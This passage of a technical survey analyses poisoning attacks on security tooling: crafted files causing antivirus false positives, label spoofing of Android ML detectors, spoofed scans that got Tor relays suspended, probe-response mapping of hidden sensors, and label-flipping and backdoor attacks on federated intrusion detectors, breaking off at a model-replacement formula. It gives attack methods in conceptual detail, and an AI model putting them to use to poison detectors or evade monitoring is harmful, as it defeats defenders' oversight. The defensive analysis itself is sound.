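The two companies explained the copying differently. Kalkuhl (2010) blamed product tests. Magazines preferred cheap tests on huge collections of files. Testers could not check all these files by hand, so they partly relied on the verdicts of several scanners to decide which were malicious. A company that correctly passed a clean file could then score worse than one that copied other scanners' mistaken detection of it. ESET instead blamed anyone who added or counted a detection without validating it. Both explanations can be true, and the companies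 soon said in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all major points. In the same year, AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) noted that some of the data the testers received from the industry seemed poisoned with clean files reported as widespread malware.

Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test from 2012 or earlier. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files that it had modified slightly, and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. Only Sharov's recollection supports this account, and heuristics could again explain the first seven detections. Unlike Kaspersky Lab, Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so its test resembled an attack by an outsider rather than by a malicious participant.

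### The attacks on Microsoft

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson portal service and a utility called File Scout. The conference abstract *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The abstract traces the error to hundreds of crafted files that had reached the company's systems a day earlier.

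The attacker had inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into clean programs. The fragments went into the resource section, which holds a Windows program's icons and similar data, so they did nothing when the program ran. The attacker then uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses.

Microsoft's system misclassified the files as disguised malware and generated "proactive" signatures, which are meant to catch a sample and its future variants. But apart from the inserted fragments, the samples were ordinary software, so the system built its signatures from clean code, and they matched the genuine programs on customers' machines. An allergy attack on a worm-signature generator has the same outcome. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures made the same mistake.

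Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. They assumed the attacker was looking for holes in the automation, in which case the false alarms may have been a by-product.

A second series, of about 2,000 junk files that seemed designed to find weak signatures, began on 29 April and was still running when Batchelder and Jia presented their findings in October. Microsoft's automated system also used "static" signatures, each meant to match one particular file. These relied on a CRC, a short checksum for catching accidental errors in data. An attacker can easily alter a file to give it a chosen CRC value. The signature of one junk file also matched a known trojan called Simda. Another matched VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old Nintendo games, so a signature written against that junk file would have flagged the game program too. Batchelder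 and Jia called this an "almost" false positive.

They feared that the attacker would combine the two methods. The attacker could take a real piece of malware, alter it until its static signature also matched a victim's clean program, and insert a fragment that made a trusted scanner flag it. Microsoft would then write the signature automatically and delete the victim's program from its customers' computers. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

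Antivirus companies also passed the crafted files to services that collect samples, and those services passed them on to the people who grade antivirus products. Two of the files turned up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German testing laboratory. A company that sensibly ignored these junk files could now lose points for it, which was the incentive Kalkuhl had complained about three years earlier.

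### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft now tries to recognise crafted clean files automatically, and it writes only static signatures for them. A static signature can block the doctored printer installer without matching the genuine one.

This repair depends on static signatures being reliable, so Microsoft also had to fix the CRC weakness. Static signatures now require a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint designed to resist forgery. Researchers have since constructed pairs of files with the same SHA-1 value, but making a new file match the fingerprint of someone else's existing program is far harder.

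Another possible weakness was telemetry, the reports that customers' antivirus programs send back about the files they encounter. Microsoft uses these reports to judge a file's reputation, so an attacker who forged them could make a clean file look suspicious. Microsoft began monitoring the reports for anomalies. It looked closely at the reports sent through Tor, which came from about one machine in 100,000, and found no sign of forgery.

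The remaining repairs dealt with trust between companies. Microsoft's automated system stopped giving a file "credit" for detections in these cases, so an attacker should gain less by planting a fragment that a trusted scanner recognises. Microsoft also began requiring partners to attest to the origin of the samples they shared. Nobody had seen any of the crafted files in the wild, so a truthful statement of origin would have made them look suspicious. A partner could still lie or unknowingly pass on someone else's false statement.

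### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly causing false positives in rivals' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They said the campaign had lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his software. By their account, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months studying how rival scanners worked, then put bad code into common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

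Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with harmless files, which it had made public. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, wrote that his company had itself been a victim. For several months before November 2012, its laboratory had received slightly modified copies of the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the QQ messaging program. Each contained malicious code, apparently placed where an automated system would look for it. The laboratory stored several dozen of these files as malware. When the programs' real makers released updates, Kaspersky Lab's scanner flagged the updates because they resembled the stored files.

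Two weeks after its first story, Reuters described emails from 2009 that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one, he wrote that he wanted to hit AVG with "falses". In another, he wrote that the company would definitely use "rubbing out", and that it had already worked against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. A former employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said Kaspersky Lab had faked detections there because Jiangmin was copying them. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

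Nobody publicly established who made the crafted files. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and the emails, even if genuine, do not show that anyone attacked AVG. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples over about four years, the last in early 2013. These dates fit the alleged peak of the campaign, but they would also fit any other attacker active then. Kaspersky Lab declined to give Reuters copies of the fake samples it said it had received.

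People in the industry had other suspects. Avast's chief operating officer thought well-equipped malware writers had carried out the attacks for fun. According to Eugene Kaspersky, affected companies held a closed meeting in 2013 and discussed whether the culprit was an antivirus company or a malware author who wanted to learn how to avoid detection. A manager at Symantec, a competitor of Kaspersky Lab, said his company had investigated the attacks and did not suspect Kaspersky Lab. A sceptical comment piece in The Register, *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis*, quoted him and argued that a company so dependent on cooperation had little to gain from sabotage. Batchelder had told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because the weakness was how much the companies trusted each other.

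By then, that trust had declined. Security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts as readily. In 2015, VirusTotal started a project in which large software makers supply their genuine files so that scanners can be checked against them (VirusTotal, 2015). The following year, it ruled that a company could receive other scanners' results only if it contributed a scanner of its own, and that new scanners needed certification or independent reviews. The rule excludes companies that only take verdicts, but companies that contribute a scanner can still copy verdicts from others.

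### Mislabelled apps in Android training data

Antivirus companies may have become more careful with each other's verdicts, but developers of machine-learning detectors still use those verdicts as training labels. They commonly download files from VirusTotal and label a file malicious if more than a set number of scanners flag it. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trust Under Siege* how an outside attacker could exploit this to poison Android malware detectors, a method they call label spoofing.

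The attacker unpacks a harmless app, adds a tiny file that scanners already know as malicious, and repacks the app. One such file, a 55-byte image that scanners associate with a malware family called Chopper, goes into the app's resource folder, where it does nothing. Scanners recognise it and flag the whole app. The detectors' developers, however, train on features such as the app's permissions and the functions it calls, and their tools ignore the resource folder. The training data therefore contain an app that has all the features of a harmless program but is labelled "malicious". Unlike in ordinary clean-label poisoning, the attacker can cause the wrong label.

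Lan and colleagues uploaded to VirusTotal 160 apps to which they had added a malicious file. On average, 13 of the 62 scanners in use flagged each app, well above the handful of detections that many developers require, and no app went undetected. As a control, the researchers also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repacked without the malicious file, and no scanner flagged any, which is strong evidence that the added file caused the detections. The scanners could have reached their verdicts without copying each other, since they all recognised the same planted file.

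The researchers simulated the rest to avoid polluting public data further. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained the detector on 80% of them. For a general attack, they relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious. For a targeted attack, they added copies of the TikTok app, each with one feature changed, and labelled them malicious so that the detector would learn to flag the real TikTok.

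The table shows results for five detectors, three using a feature set called Drebin and one each using MaMaDroid and MalScan. The middle columns give the share of malware each detector caught when its developer allowed it to flag only 0.1% of harmless apps. The last two columns give the share of runs in which five near-copies, 0.015% of the training data, made the detector flag TikTok.

| Detector | Malware caught, no poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | TikTok flagged, 0.1% false positives allowed | TikTok flagged, 1% allowed |
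|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 60% | 80% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 80% | 100% |

Lan and colleagues overstate the general attack's effect on most of these detectors when they describe it as denial of service with as little as 1% poisoned data. At that level, only the neural network lost more than four percentage points, and its results varied widely between runs even without poison. When the developer allowed 1% false positives, no detector lost more than about two points. An attacker would also need 328 altered apps in the training set to reach 1%.

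The targeted attack is more worrying because it needs few files and barely affects the detector's overall accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss it. A stricter threshold, set at 0.1% false positives, protected some detectors. The support vector machine never flagged TikTok at that threshold, even with 1,000 near-copies, but the boosted trees flagged it in half the runs once there were 50. However, the researchers tested only one target and created the near-copies as lists of features rather than working apps.

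They also tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which looks for training examples whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. The near-copies of TikTok are close together and all have the same false label, so most of their neighbours have that label too. With 100 near-copies in the data and 1% false positives allowed, every detector still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs. With 0.1% allowed, the defence stopped the attack on the MalScan detector but cut the share of malware that detector caught from 63% to 15%. Against the general attack, the defence helped the neural network but harmed the boosted trees.

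Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could exempt some legitimate apps by keeping a list of their makers' genuine digital signatures. This would keep scanners from flagging the real TikTok. But repacking an app invalidates its maker's signature, so the altered copies would still enter the training data with their false labels.

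## The forged scans that got Tor relays reported and suspended in 2024

In October 2024, someone got innocent servers in the anonymity network Tor reported and suspended by sending packets with a false sender address. Tor passes its users' encrypted traffic through several of its thousands of volunteer-run servers, called relays. The method was simpler than in the antivirus cases, where attackers had to craft files that scanners would misjudge.

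*Defending the Tor network* (Gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account of the episode, dates the first complaints to 20 October. Complainants accused Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of available relays, of scanning strangers' machines for open ports. By the end of the month, relay operators were receiving the same complaints. Most of these operators ran non-exit relays, which pass traffic only between Tor users and other relays and have no reason to contact anyone else's server.

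### Why a first packet proves nothing about its sender

Every internet packet carries a destination address and a source address. Routers need only the destination to deliver it. The sender's software fills in the source and can use any address.

Someone forging a source address usually can't complete the three-packet exchange that opens a TCP connection. The client first sends a SYN, a request to connect. The server answers with a SYN-ACK containing a number picked from about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the client has to acknowledge that number in an ACK before it can send a user name or password. If the source address is forged, the SYN-ACK goes to the address's real owner, and the forger never sees the number.

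*TOR Network DOS Attack*, an explanation of the case by the security company Active Countermeasures, compares the two exchanges packet by packet. The opening SYNs are effectively identical, but the third packets differ. A real client sends an ACK, while an innocent machine that receives an unexpected SYN-ACK sends a reset, which closes the connection. A sensor that records only the SYN therefore can't distinguish an attacker from a victim.

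*Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by Osservatorio Nessuno, a non-profit that supports Tor, describes the traffic as password guessing. Forged packets cannot complete the connection needed to guess a password, so the reports can only have recorded attempts to connect.

### The replies that gave the forgery away

On 29 October, Pierre Bourdon, a software engineer who runs relays, received a complaint through his hosting company, Hetzner. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, he told other operators that he had found no outgoing scans in his network logs. But all four of his relay machines were receiving a trickle of stray replies, known as backscatter. These were SYN-ACKs and resets from port 22, the port used for SSH logins, on computers all over the world. His machines had not contacted any of these computers, so somebody else must have done so using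 their IP addresses.

Forging the scans made sense as a way to draw complaints but not as a way to find open ports, since a forger never learns which ports are open. One operator in the discussion had 11 addresses at Hetzner, three of them with relays, and received complaints about only those three. Another blocked all outgoing traffic to the complaining company's network on 30 October and still received a report of traffic from his relay on 3 November. Palmer (2024) pointed out in the same thread that such a block cannot stop the forged packets, because they enter the internet somewhere else. The block can still help an operator show that the packets did not come from the accused machine.

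Someone also asked how many of the complaints were made up without any packets being sent. The log lines alone were not enough to tell, but the backscatter is good evidence that at least a large part of the forged traffic was actually sent.

### From three packets to a suspended server

The complaints were based on very little traffic. In the Tor Project's public ticket *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning*, one report against a directory authority listed about one connection every several hours. A network architect at MIT received a complaint based on three SYN packets.

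Many of the complaints came from one company, Watchdog Cyber Defense. In *A plea to ignore abuse reports* (2024), Bourdon told network operators that the company automatically complained about every address that appeared as the source of a SYN packet to port 22 on its network, without trying to exclude forged ones. Each complaint went to the hosting company responsible for the address, which had to decide what to do based on a few log lines. Operators described very different outcomes in the discussions with Bourdon and Palmer, and in replies to Gus (2024), who later announced there that the attack had ended.

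| Hosting company | What operators said it did |
|---|---|
| Hetzner | Forwarded the complaints, and told Bourdon that it did not usually act on reports of this kind |
| OVH | Sent one operator four complaints about two relays, but suspended neither |
| Vultr | Closed four complaints after the operator explained the forgery |
| IONOS | Locked an account with about ten servers |
| Dataclub | Shut down a relay without notice |
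| An unnamed data centre | Cut the power to a volunteer's own server, which was offline for about 72 hours |

In the Tor Project's *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22*, an operator reported voluntarily shutting down four relays because he feared Hetzner would suspend his whole account, including his other servers. Some hosting companies blocked the directory authorities' addresses. A relay that cannot reach enough of those authorities drops off the list of available relays, even if nobody has complained about it.

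Blocklists give the attacker a wider effect because they reach every subscriber and usually cover more than port 22. Gus thought the attacker wanted to get relays onto such lists. It is unclear how many relay addresses ended up on them. Active Countermeasures explains that a list's maintainers might not notice the forgery because they often receive just an address and an accusation, or only the opening SYN. Even with all three packets, matching them up takes a lot of memory and processing time on a busy connection.

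People can mistake an address's bad reputation for evidence against it. In *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, a discussion on a privacy forum, an affected operator said he had explained the forgery to a company that had complained. The company replied with a link to the VirusTotal page for his address as proof that his machine was infected.

### What the attack achieved

On 7 November, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, a security firm, and several helpers traced the forged packets to their origin and got it shut down. According to Gus, the attack had temporarily taken a few relays offline but had not affected Tor's users.

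The attackers claimed a much larger effect. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that they had boasted on a blog of bringing Tor to a partial halt, supposedly to punish distributors of child sexual abuse material. OCCRP wrote that some users' access had been blocked, but gave no measurements. Gus told OCCRP that between 50 and 150 relays had gone down for a time. That is more than "a few", but still a small part of a network with thousands of relays, so the claim of a partial halt looks exaggerated.

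The Tor Project's figures are rough, and it wanted to reassure its users. One operator asked for a proper count, because most relay operators weren't on the mailing list. He knew of about 20 servers lost at IONOS alone and called the attack "surprisingly successful", because it should have had no effect. The owner of about half of those servers was less sure of the cause. She had rented about 13 of the cheapest machines on offer and thought this might also have looked like abuse.

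After the source was shut down, one operator still saw forged packets until 9 November, and complaints continued for several days. Roger Dingledine, a co-founder of Tor, suggested that the attackers might have moved to another host or that somebody else might have copied them. He also thought the operator might have misread harmless traffic, but the operator denied this.

### Stopping the forgery, or refusing to report it

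The oldest remedy is BCP 38, a 1998 recommendation that internet providers accept packets from a customer only if the source address is assigned to that customer. A provider that follows it would drop any packets a customer sent with the forged address of a Tor relay at Hetzner. Providers have to do this close to the sender, because a large carrier legitimately passes on packets from everywhere and cannot tell which are forged.

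Many providers have adopted the recommendation, but a forger needs only one that has not. Part of the problem is that a provider that filters bears the cost while other networks get the benefit. CAIDA, an internet research group, runs a project that puts some pressure on the remaining providers. Volunteers install a program that tries to send a few forged packets from their own network, and the results show which networks let them out.

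Defenders who publish reports can protect bystanders, without waiting for every provider to act, by reporting only completed connections. AbuseIPDB has this rule, and IPThreat's *Submission requirements* sets the same condition for another blocklist. The rule would have excluded the Tor complaints, because the log lines that operators posted are marked "denied" or "blocked", which means the reporting company's own firewall refused the connections before they were completed.

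The rule requires a sensor to accept connections from strangers, as a honeypot does, which an ordinary company firewall should not do. Real scanners that send one SYN and move on also go unreported. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a list that other people use to block traffic, since a lone SYN does almost no harm. Even when every reporter is honest, an attacker could still trick the victim's own machine into connecting to a sensor, for instance through a web service that fetches any link it receives.

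Pooled data can sometimes reveal a forgery too. DShield's *Increase in Number of Sources January 3rd and 4th* describes a sudden rise in addresses that seemed to be scanning for SSH and Telnet, an older remote-login service. Login attempts at DShield's honeypots did not rise with it. 1,174 of the addresses were in an unassigned block, and none from that block had appeared the day before. DShield took this as a strong hint that the scans were forged. The Tor attacker was harder to catch this way because the forged addresses belonged to real machines.

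During the attack, Morris advised hosting companies, as a stopgap, to ignore complaints about port 22 scans from a published list of Tor addresses. This spared the relays, but while it lasted, anyone who broke into a listed relay could have scanned from it with little risk that the hosting company would act on a complaint. According to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*, Watchdog Cyber Defense began work on a way to recognise forged addresses after Bourdon's plea.

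### Learning systems fed by the same reports

The attack needed no machine learning on either side. A fixed rule that sends a complaint for every SYN packet is enough to explain the reports, and the hosting companies could have used staff or simple thresholds to decide when to suspend. The attack therefore doesn't show how well an AI defender would have performed. It resembles the allergy attacks on worm-signature generators, in which the attacker also relied on an automatic response.

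A learning system would still have started from the same false evidence. If a developer trains a model to score addresses, using abuse complaints as labels, Tor relays enter the training data as examples of hostile machines. The better the model fits that data, the more reliably it scores the relays as hostile. A language-model agent that read one of the complaints would have found little wrong with it, because the packets did arrive at the stated times and only the sender's identity was false.

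More capable software could help if it had access to other evidence, but could do little without it. An agent that looked up the accused addresses might have noticed that nearly all of them were on Tor's public list of relays, or asked the operators to check for backscatter.

### Finding the sensors by watching the reports

To provoke complaints with little effort, an attacker needs to know which networks send them. One relay operator suspected that the Tor attacker had made a list of these networks, but nobody confirmed this. An attacker could make one by scanning from a rented server and noting which networks complained.

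Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon (2005), in *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks*, showed how to find sensors whose locations are secret. Their main example was the SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs DShield and collected firewall logs from about 2,000 organisations. It published daily statistics for each port, including how many monitored addresses had received traffic on it. Even a single SYN packet sent to a sensor would appear in these figures. An attacker could send one to an address on a port that normally saw little traffic, wait about two hours, and check the public report for it.

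The attacker saves time by testing addresses in groups, using a different port for each group. Suppose two sensors are hidden among 1,000 addresses and the attacker uses ten quiet ports. The attacker probes the first hundred addresses on one port, the next hundred on another, and so on. If the report shows two targets on a single port, one round has ruled out 900 addresses. Dividing the remaining hundred in the same way finds both sensors in at most four rounds, or eight hours. Testing one address per round would take up to 83 days.

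Other people's traffic can distort the counts. To correct for this on a port that normally gets fewer than five reports, the attacker sends five packets to each address instead of one, then divides the reported total by five and rounds down.

Bethencourt and colleagues simulated the attack on the centre's actual set of 687,340 monitored addresses, starting from the 2.1 billion addresses where a sensor could be. In each case the attacker found every sensor, with no false positives.

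| Attacker's upload speed | Cable modems needed in 2005 | Data sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Mbit/s | about 12 | 440 GB | 33 days, 17 hours |
| 38.4 Mbit/s | about 250 | 687 GB | 4 days, 16 hours |
| 384 Mbit/s | about 2,500 | 1,300 GB | 2 days, 22 hours |

An attacker could do even better by joining Symantec's DeepSight network, which told its members how many others had seen each event in their logs. The attacker would send each target a packet with the target's own address written into the forged source address, and submit matching log entries to DeepSight. From DeepSight's answers, the attacker could identify the sensors after a single pass over the internet.

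An attacker who has the list can avoid the sensors or flood them with junk data. A worm could carry the list and skip every monitored address as it spreads, which would also deprive the signature generators that rely on such sensors of the data they learn from. The damage is close to permanent, because organisations cannot easily change their addresses.

The operators of Dataplane.org, a more recent sensor network, feared an attack of this kind in August 2023. APNIC's *Destination-Adjacent Source Address spoofing* (2024) describes queries that reached their sensors with forged source addresses immediately next to the sensors' own. Dataplane.org's public feeds then listed those addresses, which could have revealed roughly where the sensors were. The operators compared how many network hops the packets had travelled to each sensor and placed the source in East Asia. They tentatively concluded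 that it was an academic experiment. The packets reached between 80 and 90% of the sensors, although a network can safely drop outside traffic that has one of the network's own addresses as its source.

Probe-response attacks can work even when published reports hide the addresses, because the port, the time or the packet's length can also identify a probe. Bethencourt and colleagues suggested discarding a random four-fifths of the incoming logs before compiling the statistics. A large worm outbreak would still be visible, but a single probe would go unnoticed 80% of the time, and the attacker would need to send about 20 probes per address to cut the chance of them all going unnoticed to about 1% ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). A centre can also charge for queries or delay its reports. A delay slows attacks that need many rounds of probes but hardly hinders those that need only one, and it deprives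 defenders of early warning.

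## Intrusion detectors trained jointly by federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious participant sends only model parameters, which an analyst cannot check by reading, and these affect every member through the joint detector. By contrast, a false report to a blocklist concerns one address, and an analyst who doubts it can at least read it.

Busnel and Lavaur distinguish attacks that damage a detector's performance in general from attacks that target its performance on one class of traffic. The second kind is more useful to an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed, since operators may well investigate a detector that suddenly performs badly everywhere. The attacker can tamper with the training data, by flipping labels or planting a backdoor, or tamper with the finished model before sending it.

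### Teaching the detector that attacks are harmless

In a label-flipping attack, the participant changes the labels on its training examples and leaves the traffic data alone. Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, describe an attacker who picks a source class and relabels its examples as a target class. An attacker who wants password guessing to go unnoticed, for example, marks the password-guessing records at the site they control as harmless. They then train the local model in the usual way and send the server a model of ordinary size.

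How much this achieves depends on what the other members know about password guessing. Many detectors calculate a probability $p$ that a flow is hostile. Each training example moves the score behind $p$ in proportion to $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 for an example labelled hostile and 0 for one labelled harmless. If $p$ is 0.9, a correctly labelled example pushes the score up by 0.1 units, while a flipped one pushes it down by 0.9. With $a$ correct and $b$ flipped examples across the federation, the pushes cancel when

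$$a(1-p) = b\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If ten members hold equal numbers of password-guessing examples and one flips the labels on all of its own, $p$ settles at 0.9 and the detector still raises the alarm. But if only two members have ever seen the attack, and the malicious one holds three times as many examples as the other, $p$ settles at 0.25 and the detector classifies password guessing as harmless at every site. This simplified calculation treats all password-guessing flows as alike and ignores that members usually take several training steps between rounds.

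Thein and colleagues' attacker can also mark harmless traffic as hostile, which raises the number of false positives. An attacker could trigger these deliberately, for example to make the members' firewalls block a rival's software updates. Some pairs of classes are easier to swap than others. In its experiments, *WeiDetect* (2025) flipped labels between the classes that the clean model already confused most often.

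### Experiments with flipped labels

*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested a federation of three participants, one of them malicious, on CICIDS2017, a public collection of simulated office traffic and attacks from 2017. Each participant trained 100 decision trees, which classify a network flow through a series of yes-or-no tests. The server combined all 300 trees into one forest that classified flows by vote, rather than averaging the participants' models. The malicious participant reversed the labels of a random share of its examples, marking hostile traffic as harmless and harmless traffic as hostile.

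| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the joint forest | Accuracy of the attacker's own trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The joint forest hardly changed, because 200 honest trees outvoted 100 bad ones. But the attack does reduce the margin for error. In an honest forest, more than half of the trees must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. If all 100 of the attacker's trees are wrong, only 51 of the 200 honest trees, about a quarter, need to be wrong too. This made no difference on CICIDS2017, where the honest trees were almost never wrong. It could matter for an attack that is harder to recognise, or one that the honest members have rarely seen. In this experiment they had seen every type, because Muallem and colleagues gave 60% of each type to one participant and shared out the rest.

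The last entry in the table, an accuracy of 84% with 60% of the labels reversed at random, is odd. At that rate most examples of every kind carry the wrong label, so a model that learned them faithfully would be wrong more often than right. The result suggests that something in the experiment differed from the description. Muallem and colleagues ran the experiment only once. They also think voting made the forest resistant, and they expect a detector that averages parameters to suffer more.

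*Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) gives some support for that expectation. On the same dataset, it reports that a joint detector's accuracy under label flipping rose from 84.3% to 97.1% once the server could identify the bad participants. The two experiments differ in more than the combining step, so they don't isolate its effect.

In *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found that label flipping can do significant damage, especially when it targets particular classes. Their longer study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), found that the effects range from severe to greatly reduced, depending on the training settings and the dataset. Based on the formula above, one reason may be that an attacker who is harmless when all members of a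 federation see the same attacks can be dangerous when each member sees different ones.

### One poisoned participant in ten

In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues poisoned one of the ten participants in a federation that used federated averaging. They took about a million flows from each of two public datasets, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, and gave each participant a tenth of the training data. The table shows the joint detector's accuracy at some of the label-flipping rates they tested.

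| Labels flipped at one site | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.80% | 80.27% |
| 1% | 4.28% | 85.54% |
| 3% | 96.80% | 10.00% |
| 10% | 3.20% | 88.16% |
| 20% | 12.81% | 17.95% |
| 25% | 92.04% | 70.97% |

The detectors had probably learned very little to begin with, which would explain why about 840 false labels among 839,000 examples appeared to ruin the first one, while 25 times as many barely harmed it. The values 96.80% and 3.20% add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if 96.8% of the test flows belonged to one class and the model gave every flow the same answer, sometimes the right one for that class and sometimes the wrong one. The participants' average training error also suggests that the detectors had learned little. Without any attack, it was 0.64 on the first dataset, close to the 0.69 scored by a model that rates every flow as equally likely to be hostile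 or harmless.

The paper's conclusions are hard to reconcile with these results. According to its abstract, label flipping does not significantly affect accuracy, but according to its conclusion, the attack is ineffective because the drops in accuracy are so visible. Nowroozi and colleagues consider "feature poisoning" more dangerous. In this attack, the participant leaves the labels alone and alters the feature that influences the classifier most. Accuracy and the reported success rate both stayed high in most runs and were almost identical, at 96.42% and 96.28% with 1% of the data altered. The success rate appears to be the accuracy on test flows with that feature changed. If so, a high value means that the change made little difference and the attack failed. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much harm one bad participant in ten can do.

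### Planting a backdoor for one kind of traffic

Label flipping contradicts the examples that honest members hold. A backdoor avoids this conflict by training the model to mislabel traffic that contains a trigger not found in honest traffic.

An attacker might choose an unusual length of pause between packets as the trigger. They set the pause to that length in some records of password guessing and label these records harmless. All other records, including ordinary password guessing, keep their correct labels. The model trained on this mixture learns that password guessing is hostile unless the pause is present, so the detector lets the attacker through when they later guess passwords with that pause. In the formula above, $a$ is zero for flows with the trigger, because no honest member has an example that would correct the model.

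Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) measured how few poisoned records are needed to plant a backdoor in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They trained a single detector, without federation, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which describes each flow with more than 80 features, such as its duration and the gaps between packets. For brute-force attacks such as password guessing, the backdoor worked in 28% of cases when they poisoned 0.001% of the training data, in 79% at 0.002%, and in every case at 0.005%. In a training set of ten million flows, those percentages equal 100, 200 and 500 flows. Accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 97%.

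The paper claims that the lowest of these shares is enough for a highly effective backdoor. The brute-force test doesn't support this, but some triggers that combined two features succeeded almost every time at the lowest levels tested. Timing features made the best single triggers. Triggers based on packets per second needed more poisoning unless the researchers combined two of them.

These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could do, because Spelter and colleagues changed values in a table instead of sending traffic. One of their best triggers was the total time between packets travelling back from the victim, which an attacker can influence but not set exactly. Some detectors also have weaknesses that an intruder who knows of them can exploit without poisoning the model to plant a backdoor. In one model, changing a timing feature that was not the trigger made about 80% of the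 attack flows pass as benign.

In a federation, the attacker also has to overcome averaging. The 500 poisoned flows are only 0.05% of the attacker's own million. The server combines models, not records, so with ten members of equal size, the change those flows cause in the attacker's model reaches the joint model at a tenth of its strength in each round. Honest members have no data that directly contradict that change, but their training can still weaken it while adjusting the model for other reasons.

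### Compromised devices in ordinary homes

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling any participant. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attacked a jointly trained detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System* (2020). Each home's router, called a security gateway, monitors the devices' traffic and trains a neural network to predict what they normally send. The gateway raises an alarm when the traffic doesn't match the prediction. An aggregator combines the gateways' models.

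The attacker controls some of the devices but none of the gateways. A compromised camera sends a little malware traffic among its normal traffic, too little for the gateway to detect. The gateway trains its model on all the traffic it hasn't flagged, on the assumption that this traffic is normal, so the model learns to expect the malware's behaviour. The gateway then shares what the model has learned, without any tampering by the attacker. After enough training rounds, gateways in other homes also treat the malware as normal. The slow poisoning of traffic baselines described earlier exploited the same assumption, but the damage stayed within one network.

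Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 home gateways, each with about two hours of traffic. The traffic was recorded from 46 devices and covered several stages of Mirai, malware that took over more than 145,000 devices and used them to flood websites. The gateways overlooked the injected traffic if it was no more than about 37% of the benign traffic on average. When 25 of the 100 homes had compromised devices and malware traffic equaled a fifth of the benign traffic, the joint detector stopped raising alarms for the malware. With more compromised homes, the attack needed less malware traffic per home. It failed when only five homes were compromised.

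Compromising a quarter of the homes would be hard in a large federation. If a manufacturer trained its detector in a million homes, the attacker would need footholds in 250,000 of them, more than all the devices in the Mirai figure. In a pilot project with 100 homes, the attacker would need only 25. The simulated attacker also knew everything about the target system, which a real attacker would have to find out.

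The success of a backdoor attack depends on more than the number of compromised members. In a thesis, Merzouk (2024) varied four parameters of a backdoor attack on a federated intrusion detector and measured how well the backdoor stayed hidden and how consistently it worked. Merzouk found that each parameter could determine whether the attack succeeded. An attacker who cannot rehearse on a similar federation may therefore get the settings wrong.

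### Replacing the joint model in one round

A participant that controls its own software can do much more than an infected camera, because it can send any numbers it chooses. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the most direct use of this freedom, which they called model replacement.

The attacker starts from the current joint model $G$ and trains a model $X$ that has the backdoor and otherwise performs well. If they simply submitted $X$, averaging would dilute it. They submit this instead:

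$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G) + G, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}.$$

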